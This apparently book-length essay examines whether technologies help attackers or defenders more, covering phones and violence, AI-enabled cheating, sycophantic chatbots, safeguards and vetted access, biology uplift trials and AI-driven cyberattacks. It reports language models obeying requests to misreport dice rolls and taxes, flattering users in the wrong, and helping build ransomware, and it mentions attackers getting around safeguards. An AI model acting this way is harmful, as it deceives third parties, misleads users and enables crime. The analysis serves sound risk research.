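### Phones and violence in Africa

Pierskalla and Hollenbach's *Technology and Collective Action* (2013) compares mobile coverage in early 2007 with organised violence in 2008 across 10,674 squares of Africa, each about 55 by 55 km. It counts events that killed at least one person in a conflict with at least 25 deaths. About 37% of squares had coverage, and 3.3% had violence.

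Phone companies build where customers live, so the researchers allowed for population, income, terrain, earlier violence and distance from the capital and the border. A typical square without coverage had about a 1% chance of violence. Coverage raised this by about half a percentage point in the simplest analysis, and by one to three points in analyses that allowed for differences between countries. They also compared each square with itself over three years, as coverage spread to 42.5% of squares, and found that gaining coverage raised the chance of violence by about one percentage point.

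The exact size of the effect is doubtful. Another method used differences in the quality of countries' regulation, which affects phone coverage but supposedly has no other effect on violence. Its estimates of 18 and 29 percentage points are hard to believe when only 3.3% of squares had any violence.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach think phones helped rebel leaders stop members from leaving the risks to others and coordinate distant groups. Governments probably already had better communications, so phones would have helped them less. If so, the weaker side gained more, as weak pupils did from Gyan Shala's software. Phone coverage also increased a broader set of events, including protests and strikes, so phones may have helped people organise for many purposes. Some rebels fight brutal governments, so more organised violence doesn't necessarily mean that phones served worse aims.

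Phones might also have made violence more visible without making it more common. The data came largely from news reports, and a killing is more likely to reach a newspaper if witnesses have phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach replied that deaths tend to get reported anyway. They also found that the effect was weaker far from capitals, where phones should have made the most difference to reporting. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) later added in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* that journalists often give only the nearest city as the location, which is also where phone coverage usually starts. They calculated that these location errors probably don't explain the whole result, but that the true effect is probably much smaller.

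### Phones and violence in Iraq

Shapiro and Weidmann studied Iraq from 2004 to 2009 and found the opposite. They obtained the locations and start dates of about 2,400 phone towers from Zain, the country's largest mobile company. They combined these with military records of about 169,000 attacks, mostly on Coalition and Iraqi government forces. Soldiers recorded the attacks whether or not civilians had phones, so reporting is less of a problem than in the African study.

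The researchers first compared monthly changes in the number of towers in 63 districts with changes in attacks a month later. In the strictest analysis, about two extra towers predicted one fewer attack, a 10% drop. The effect faded after about two months and was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

The evidence from individual towers is stronger. Some towers brought coverage to new places, while others added capacity where phones already worked. If Zain had simply built towers where it expected peace, violence should have fallen around both kinds. Shapiro and Weidmann compared attacks in the 120 days before and after each of 1,859 towers started working. Where at least half of a tower's area was new to coverage, attacks fell by 0.67 per fifteen days relative to the trend around other towers, or about 40% of the average number.

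Attempted roadside bombings clearly fell, even though phones gave insurgents new ways to set off the bombs. Attacks from a distance, such as mortar fire, rose slightly around the new phone towers, perhaps because insurgents wanted to avoid entering places where residents could now report them. Insurgents don't seem to have just moved their attacks nearby, because violence also fell in a four-kilometre ring around the newly covered areas.

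Shapiro and Weidmann think the main reason was tips from civilians. Someone with a mobile phone can report a bomb from home without the neighbours finding out. Tips are secret, so the researchers had no data on them and inferred their role from where violence fell. Tapping phones mostly helps an army catch leaders who operate across a whole district, whereas tips should also reduce violence close to the new tower. Violence did fall there. The effect was also largest in Sunni districts, where the researchers thought informers had most to fear from insurgents.

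The insurgents in Iraq seem to have misjudged which side the phone network helped more. They attacked the country's water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and even threatened companies for building it too slowly. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the Taliban destroyed towers and ordered companies to turn them off at night so that villagers couldn't call in tips. Attackers' enthusiasm for a tool is therefore weak evidence that it helps them more than it helps their opponents.

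### Who gains more from communication

*Coordination and security*, a later paper by Shapiro and David Siegel, presents a mathematical model that could reconcile the two results. In the model, rebels choose how much violence to attempt, and civilians then decide whether to inform on them. Phones make it easier for rebels to organise attacks, which raises violence. They also make informing safer and give the government more calls to intercept. These two effects usually reduce violence, and they reduce it more when the government can act effectively on what it learns.

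Civilians in the model tolerate violence up to a threshold, then tell the government everything they know. Rebels therefore often limit their violence to stay below that threshold. Phones can lower the threshold by making informing safer, so violence can fall even if hardly anyone calls.

The effect of phones on violence therefore depends on whether attackers or their opponents gain more from communication. American forces in Iraq could monitor phones and act quickly on a tip. Pierskalla and Hollenbach point out that many governments in Africa were less able to do either, and that tip lines were rare there.

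This explanation is plausible, but two studies can't confirm it, since they also differ in period, data and method. Shapiro and Siegel say their model suits conflicts with capable governments and is wrong for weak states such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, so it fits Iraq much better than it fits many African wars. They also suggest that phones might make violence more likely to break out in quiet places but reduce it where fighting is already heavy. A better test would compare African countries with stronger and weaker security forces. Researchers would need to rate the forces before looking at the violence, because otherwise they could attribute any rise to a weak government and any fall to a strong one.

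Likewise, an AI model that finds a flaw in the hotel's booking system could help a burglar break in or a programmer repair it. Measuring only how much the model helps attackers would not show whether more hotels would lose their guests' card details (see *Cybercrime and fraud: unskilled attackers, skilled attackers and defenders*).

### Handing the lie to a machine

So far, rebels and informers have had the same aims with or without phones. AI might also change what people are willing to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this.

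In one experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and lying could raise that to 60. The researchers randomly assigned people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
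| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the program to report a two as a six. The results were very similar in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to use the program and about half did.

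The dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. Some of the people who appeared to cheat may have been careless or curious. The researchers got similar results with different labels on the dial, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both an AI model and another person. In the dice task, they asked for some cheating about a quarter of the time, with no clear difference between the AI and the person. In another task, people reported earnings on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 83% of their income and the person to declare 85%. So how people gave instructions seems to have mattered much more than whether a machine received them.

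However, people followed the instructions less often than AI models did. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of them in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. These models are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

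The models' obedience fits the amplification thesis. A person who wants to cheat but can't find a willing assistant lacks a kind of capacity, and AI supplies it. The dial is harder to explain this way, because people were assigned to it at random and the groups should have been equally honest to begin with. Perhaps most people wanted both to earn money and to feel honest, and the dial made it easier to do both. Measuring people's honesty without the program would have greatly underestimated how many would cheat with it.

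Delegation sometimes makes people behave worse, but *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The paper also cites research in which dishonest people preferred to deal with machines. So even if AI changed nobody's intentions, the people who choose to use it for a task might be less honest than average.

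### Chatbots that take the user's side

AI can also influence people's intentions through its advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. On average, the models also approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

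Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of such approval. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table compares those who received approval with those who received disapproval.

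| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as from AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat was the most realistic experiment and had the smallest effects. On the seven-point scales, approval made people about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to make amends. Telling people that a reply came from AI did not make it less persuasive. People rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more willing to use the same source again. The effect might therefore build up with repeated use, but each participant had only one conversation.

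No participants talked to a neutral chatbot or went without advice, so the experiments can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Either way, the advice changed what people intended to do, at least for a few minutes.

It may have done so by changing beliefs rather than values. Someone who wants to treat a friend fairly but becomes convinced they did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), an experiment with about 50 people, looked for changes in values themselves. When a chatbot argued about how wrong certain acts were, it also slightly changed how severely people wanted to punish those acts. This overall effect had disappeared two weeks later, so a change in someone's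 moral opinions may not have a lasting effect on what they want done.

Changes in intent could matter a great deal for misuse, because doubling the share of capable people who try to do harm would raise expected harm as much as doubling the number of capable people. But these participants lied for up to 25 cents or felt less inclined to apologise, which is very far from planning an attack. Treating intent as fixed is still reasonable when studying people who already have a serious plan to hurt others, but it is a poor assumption for small frauds, which many otherwise honest people might commit if a machine made fraud easy and comfortable.

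### Tools that can refuse

A phone tower carries calls from rebels and informers equally well. An AI model, however, can respond differently to two people depending on what they seem to want, and the company that runs it can decide who gets access. Companies could therefore make AI serve good aims more than bad ones, which was hardly possible with the PCs in the telecentres Toyama studied.

The simplest safeguard is to train a model to refuse requests that look harmful, but such training may not cover every kind of harm. Köbis and colleagues found that leading models had strong but imperfect protection against requests for hate speech or advice on crime, yet most still cheated at dice when told to. The most effective remedy was to include in every request an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. General reminders about honesty worked less well, so developers may have to anticipate particular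 kinds of misuse.

A company can also send risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, explains that separate programs called classifiers check each request and flag topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The system refuses a flagged request or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user when the weaker model is answering. Anthropic said that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

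Passing a request to a weaker model limits the help a harmful user gets to what that model can provide, and it hinders an honest user less than a refusal would. But a classifier has only the user's text to go on, so it sorts requests largely by subject. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines were going to the weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to catch fewer harmless requests over time.

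A filter for harmful use will always flag some honest users, because people with harmful aims are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter flags 5% of all sessions, including every malicious one. Out of a million sessions, it flags 50,000, of which only 100 are malicious. The other 49,900 belong to students, doctors, programmers and other honest users. The share of sessions a filter flags also doesn't measure how many harmful users it stops.

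### Choosing who gets the model

Vetting users avoids some of this guesswork, because a company can check who they are and what they do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Silicon Canals reports that the company held the model back because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the partners could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them, and Anthropic could see how they used it. Axios reports that Anthropic had said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards.

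The public got Fable 5 two months later. At the same time, a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. In the phone studies, the equivalent would be giving informers phone service before insurgents get it.

Restricting a model to vetted users selects them for their intent, but it may also favour those with more capacity. A large software company is easier to vet than a small hotel and can make more use of the model. The hotel would benefit if the software company repaired software they both used, but it would still have to find the flaws in its own booking system without the model. Vetting also lets the company that owns the model decide whose aims are acceptable.

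Another weakness of refusals and filters is that users can disguise their purpose. If skilled people are better at this, the safeguards will mostly stop unskilled attackers, as in the earlier hotel example.

Open-weight models have no gatekeeper, because once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't vet them, watch for misuse or take the model back. Makers can still train these models to refuse harmful requests, and the models aren't necessarily more likely to comply than others. In the dice experiment by Köbis and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the instructions to cheat fully, compared with 98% for the three closed models.

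If open models that run on a home computer stay a year or less behind the strongest models, as in Epoch AI's figures from 2025, withholding a dangerous model only delays attackers' access to similar abilities. The value of that delay depends on how many flaws defenders repair before attackers can find them with an open model.

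## Biological misuse: novices and experts

The value of withholding a model also depends on what people could do with it if nothing stopped them. In biology, people usually fear that a model could let someone with no training do a virologist's work. Researchers have tested this in a laboratory and with hard questions on a screen, and the two kinds of test gave very different results.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

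*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone got 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, but no instructions or teacher.

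The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were, in order, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The table gives success rates from the paper and from Active Site's summary.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
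| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance as the main result, compares four successes in the AI group with five in the other group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it can't rule out a useful one.

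After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling of it.

People with AI also got further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and on average they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. This progress would matter to somebody who could continue for more than eight weeks, although it doesn't itself produce a virus.

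Most forecasters had expected AI to help more. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. According to METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

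### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practising and can't easily put into words. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because watching a procedure may teach more than reading about it.

The models also gave a lot of bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with planning that people can do entirely on a computer. Sixty people got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

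If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, much of the apparent lack of manual skill was a lack of correct advice, which better models can supply. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and gave better answers to badly written questions.

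Even the newer models are unreliable planners. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning routine laboratory work with DNA, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. Given ten attempts at each of 50 planning tasks, it failed every attempt on 14 of them. Most of the errors were things an experienced biologist would routinely check, and few were about basic facts. An expert could therefore repair a plan that would fail if a novice followed it. Extra attempts also help mainly people who can recognise which plan is good.

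No laboratory trial of similar size appears to have tested the 2026 models on novices yet. The 2025 result comes from models that are now well out of date, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect a new trial could find a larger effect.

### Why the trial can't settle whether experts gain more

Hong and colleagues checked whether some participants benefited more from AI than others. Too few people succeeded at the harder tasks, so they could make the comparison only for growing cells. The effect of AI did not detectably vary with nonverbal reasoning scores (p = 0.90), earlier biology experience (p = 0.27), or earlier experience with language models (p = 0.12).

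Better reasoning was significantly associated with success among people without AI, but not among people with it. The estimated association was almost equally strong in both groups (odds ratios of 1.95 and 1.84), so the difference in significance doesn't mean that AI made reasoning ability matter less.

The trial of novices also covered a narrow range of experience. On a survey of biology experience that ran from 0 to 30, 84% of participants scored 10 or less, so the trial mostly compared people with almost no experience to people with slightly more. It could not have shown whether AI is most useful to someone with five years of training.

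Growing cells is a poor task for this purpose too. Novices could get step-by-step instructions for it from a model, and over half of them succeeded without a model. Experienced biologists would presumably succeed nearly every time without AI, so they have little room to improve. They might still gain a great deal from AI on a research problem they could not already solve.

Experts may gain more from AI than novices do. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions, spot wrong answers and fit good suggestions into work they already understand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, similarly suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices. It adds that experts may use AI to work in fields next to their own. These ideas are plausible and resemble what happened with business advice in Kenya, but they are still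 hypotheses about laboratory work.

Testing how much AI helps experts would be harder than testing how much it helps novices. METR points out that expert teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and dangerous subjects need more supervision. It recommends starting pilot studies now. People who can organise such a study are scarcer than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of biology test questions, but it took a team of four over a year. Four new leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any particular model.

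### Questions on a screen

Novices gained much more from AI when they only had to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet and several models, mostly of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

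The main reported result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Scores rose from 5% to 28% on a virology problem-solving test and from 10% to 41% on a test about human pathogens.

These gains contradict one part of the amplification thesis, that people who can do almost nothing without a technology will gain almost nothing from it. The novices could barely answer the questions with a search engine, and the models supplied much of what they lacked.

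Experts' scores were available for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three, including virology, where the experts scored 22%, and human pathogens, where they scored 31%. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and the novices 25%. This comparison shows how well novices can do with AI, but not whether they gain more from it than experts, because the experts worked without it. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. With AI and more time, they might have scored well above the novices.

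The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of the novices using it. As in Merali's trial with office workers, people weren't getting the best available answers from the model. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

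Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy took the written tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing language models. So the study covers many questions but few people, and some of the novices were unusually good at using AI.

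AI did not help novices on every task. On one long virology problem, they scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone a published paper that covered the method, so participants did not need a model to find it. Uplift can disappear when people have another source that is good enough, even if the model performs well on the subject.

### From the screen to the bench

The two studies may disagree because they set different tasks. An expert had already written the on-screen questions in the right terms, so the novice only had to pass on a correct answer. In the laboratory, participants had to work out what to ask, carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something had gone wrong. The age of the models can't explain the disagreement, since both studies used much the same ones.

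The scoring also differs. A test gives credit for each correct answer, whereas the main laboratory result counted only people who succeeded at three hard tasks, so a modest gain at each step may not show up in the final total. When Hong and colleagues measured progress step by step, they also found signs of a benefit.

The laboratory novices also made mistakes at the computer, when they planned the DNA task, so the contrast is not purely between mental and manual work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised scores on a DNA design problem from 17% to 78%, but the participants could program and the problem was clearly specified. Being able to give the model a well-defined problem may itself be a form of capacity.

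Some biologists think people overestimate tacit knowledge as a safeguard against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial gives this argument some support, because five people with almost no experience completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks using only the internet for guidance. But they had a stocked laboratory and defined goals, and the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into a single project.

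Machines may eventually take over more of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Users of such a laboratory need less practical skill. However, people built it, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations used DNA rather than living cells. Here an organisation's capacity substitutes for the user's, and the example doesn't show that a novice could do anything dangerous with the laboratory.

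### Whether experts or novices matter more

Some researchers think trials of novices test the wrong people. A trained virologist who wants to cause harm may lack only one or two things, so a little help could be enough, while a novice lacks nearly everything and can gain a lot from AI and still fail. If so, AI will make experts dangerous first, and trials of novices will reveal the danger too late. Experts may also be the only people who could use AI to create something worse than what exists in nature.

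The counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. Very few people want to cause mass death, so a larger group is much more likely to include someone who does. Suppose that one person in a million does, and that a country has 100,000 people with relevant training and 100 million without it. On average, there would be 0.1 would-be attackers with training and 100 without. If AI raised the untrained attackers' chance of success from zero to 1%, it would add one successful attacker on average, while even perfect help for the experts would add at most 0.1.

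These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about who becomes dangerous first and the other is about where most of the danger will eventually be. The reply assumes that novices have at least a small chance of succeeding at a real attack, but Active Site's trial was far too small to distinguish a 1% chance from zero. The reply also assumes that trained people are no more likely than others to want to do harm.

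Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Examples of what a model can explain are weaker evidence than a trial of what people can do with its help. The laboratory trial gives little support for such a strong claim about novices in 2025, though it has less bearing on motivated people with training.

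All these trials also used volunteers without harmful aims, so they did not test the effect of an attacker's motivation. In the Active Site trial, participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Someone planning an attack might work for years, but would also have to buy equipment without attracting attention and get past a model's safeguards. METR says it is still unknown whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

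Safeguards may not have hindered participants much in the study by Zhang and colleagues. About 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. The study took place in 2025, before companies introduced systems of refusal and vetted access with their 2026 models.

### What the AI companies have tested

OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4 is a rare trial that included both experts and less trained people, so the two groups can be compared directly. It gave 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students tasks about planning a biological threat, with or without the model. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and their completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

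People worried about experts would expect this pattern, but neither group's gain was statistically significant. With only about 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial was unlikely to detect a difference between the gains, so the experts' larger gain may be real or due to chance.

In one of two biology uplift trials that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, biologists with PhD-level training wrote a plan for a difficult virology task. Those with the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, though none of the plans was fully workable. So highly trained people do gain from AI, at least when writing plans. The trial had no novices to compare them with.

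Anthropic described an exercise in which pairs of biologists spent two days working on a plant disease problem with Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Teams of generalists with PhDs did better overall than teams of plant disease specialists, and expert graders estimated that a team's output represented 40 to 95 working days. The model seems to have made up for a lack of specialised knowledge, much as coding agents did for accountants who couldn't program.

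The generalists, however, were trained biologists working outside their speciality, not novices. Every team had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much either kind of team gained from it. It suggests that AI may widen the range of problems a trained biologist can tackle, so more people could become able to attempt a particular kind of harmful research, even if none of them were novices.

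Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to speed up work "even (or perhaps especially)" for experts in biology. It reported that getting the best scientific results still took considerable knowledge of both science and language models, and that performance fell quickly when users guided the model badly. The model also tended to accept whatever approach the user proposed, and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them, which is a bigger problem for users who can't see the flaws themselves.

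Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 needed safeguards against helping people make known biological weapons. It judged the model to be near, but not over, its threshold for helping to create new ones. It hadn't been able to test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, so these conclusions rest on experts' opinions and computer-based tests.

Many of the newest tests don't involve human users. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes OpenAI's November tests of whether its model could predict the results of experiments, invent methods in computational biology and run a simulated laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* added 100 tasks based on raw data from routine work, because existing tests may not reflect how ambiguous such data can be. These results indicate what help is available but don't show which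 users could make use of it.

Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro instead used case studies, surveys and expert judgement to identify situations in which the model could add to severe harm. The company called its estimates of that harm highly uncertain because there is little historical evidence. A measured uplift is only one of the numbers such an estimate needs.

### Design tools and the agents that run them

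Scientists also use biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data such as protein sequences, to predict how a protein will behave or to design a new one. Sandbrink expected these tools to make the worst possible harm more severe, and language models to widen the pool of people able to cause harm. A language model answers questions in plain English, but a design tool is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to design or how to make it.

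AI agents could weaken this distinction by running the design tools for people who don't know how to use them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested agents based on seven models. Many chose a suitable tool for a given function about 80% of the time, but all did worse when they had to infer the right tool from a realistic scenario. The agents could also operate two such tools, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data.

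Lee and colleagues varied how much biological detail they put in the instructions, to imitate users with different amounts of knowledge. More detail sometimes helped, but on one task many models did worse with it. This is some evidence against the idea that experts always get more out of an agent. The evidence is limited because no people took part, and a real expert could also check the result and correct the agent.

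The leading closed models often refused these tasks or were blocked from doing them, especially when the tasks involved viruses. If agents become reliable, the same system could create both of Sandbrink's dangers by letting novices start work that used to need a specialist and letting specialists do more of it. But after using the tool, someone would still have to judge whether a design was any good and then make it in a laboratory, where the novices of 2025 mostly failed.

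## Cybercrime and fraud: unskilled attackers, skilled attackers and defenders

The biology trials had to use volunteers with harmless aims. In cybercrime, people who mean harm already use AI, and governments and companies can observe some of what they do. It is much harder to find out how skilled these people are and what they would have achieved without AI.

### Forecasts for different kinds of attacker

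The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in January 2024 and again in May 2025 how much AI would help different attackers. The table shows the ratings from the 2024 forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, converted to a scale from 0 (no help) to 4 (significant help). The unskilled group includes hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and activists.

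| Part of an attack | Most capable states | Other states and organised criminals | Unskilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Writing malicious software | Possibly 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Moving through a network once inside | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying data out | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The NCSC expected unskilled attackers to gain most at the start of an attack and nothing in the middle. With AI's help, a beginner might trick a hotel receptionist into giving away a password, but still be unable to get from the receptionist's computer to the guests' card details. The NCSC described some of these gains as "from low base", so even a big improvement could leave unskilled attackers far behind state attackers.

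This forecast is inconsistent about malicious software. It predicts in the text that any help with it would probably go only to attackers who were already capable, but its table shows more help for unskilled attackers than for organised criminals.

In its later forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC predicted that only the most capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. It expected skilled criminals to get around models' safeguards and sell AI tools as a service, which would help novices. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, so skilled people would still be needed.

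These forecasts are expert judgements based partly on classified information, so outsiders can't check them. They also don't specify what attackers would use instead of AI. Criminals could already buy ready-made attack tools, and AI helps someone less if they would otherwise have bought one.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) described "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Many used agentic offensive frameworks, which let an AI agent plan and carry out a break-in. Developers originally made these frameworks to test an organisation's own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC found attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Good security practice would have prevented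 nearly all of the attacks.

This fits the forecasts that AI would mainly improve existing methods. It doesn't show whether the NCSC was right about which attackers would gain most, because the agency didn't break the rise down by attackers' skill.

The FBI put more emphasis on unskilled attackers. In a November alert about a framework called ARTEX, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), it warned that people with "minimal technical expertise" could use the framework to run complex operations against many targets at once. But the NCSC wrote that the agents' tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. Both can be true, because a framework that works like a typical attacker adds little except speed for that attacker but could give a beginner new abilities.

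On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of tools. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns back to at least October. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI named no government victims and announced no arrests. The American cybersecurity agency CISA reported "numerous" incidents but, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), gave no number and didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins.

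Japan has published better numbers, but they are weaker evidence about AI's role. Companies there reported 303 breaches through unauthorised access in September, about 10 a day, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) states only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI.

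One attack can also produce many reports, because a break-in at a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, and each may have to file. If one such attack led 300 companies to report, it would account for more than a third of October's total. Companies must report within days of discovering a breach, so some of the October reports may concern older break-ins that companies found once they started looking.

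It is hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. The FBI looks for signs such as very fast decisions, but ordinary automated tools are fast too. An attacker who used a chatbot only to plan the break-in might leave no sign of it. The rise in attacks is probably real, since agencies in several countries reported one, but nobody has measured how much of it AI caused.

### The attackers whom companies catch

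AI companies can sometimes see what an attacker asked for, which reveals more about the attacker's skill. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal based in Britain had used Claude to make ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The criminal sold it for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have built its main components without help. This looks like a clear case of AI substituting for skill. The buyers needed even less skill than the seller, but they could have bought ransomware before AI, so AI probably helped them less.

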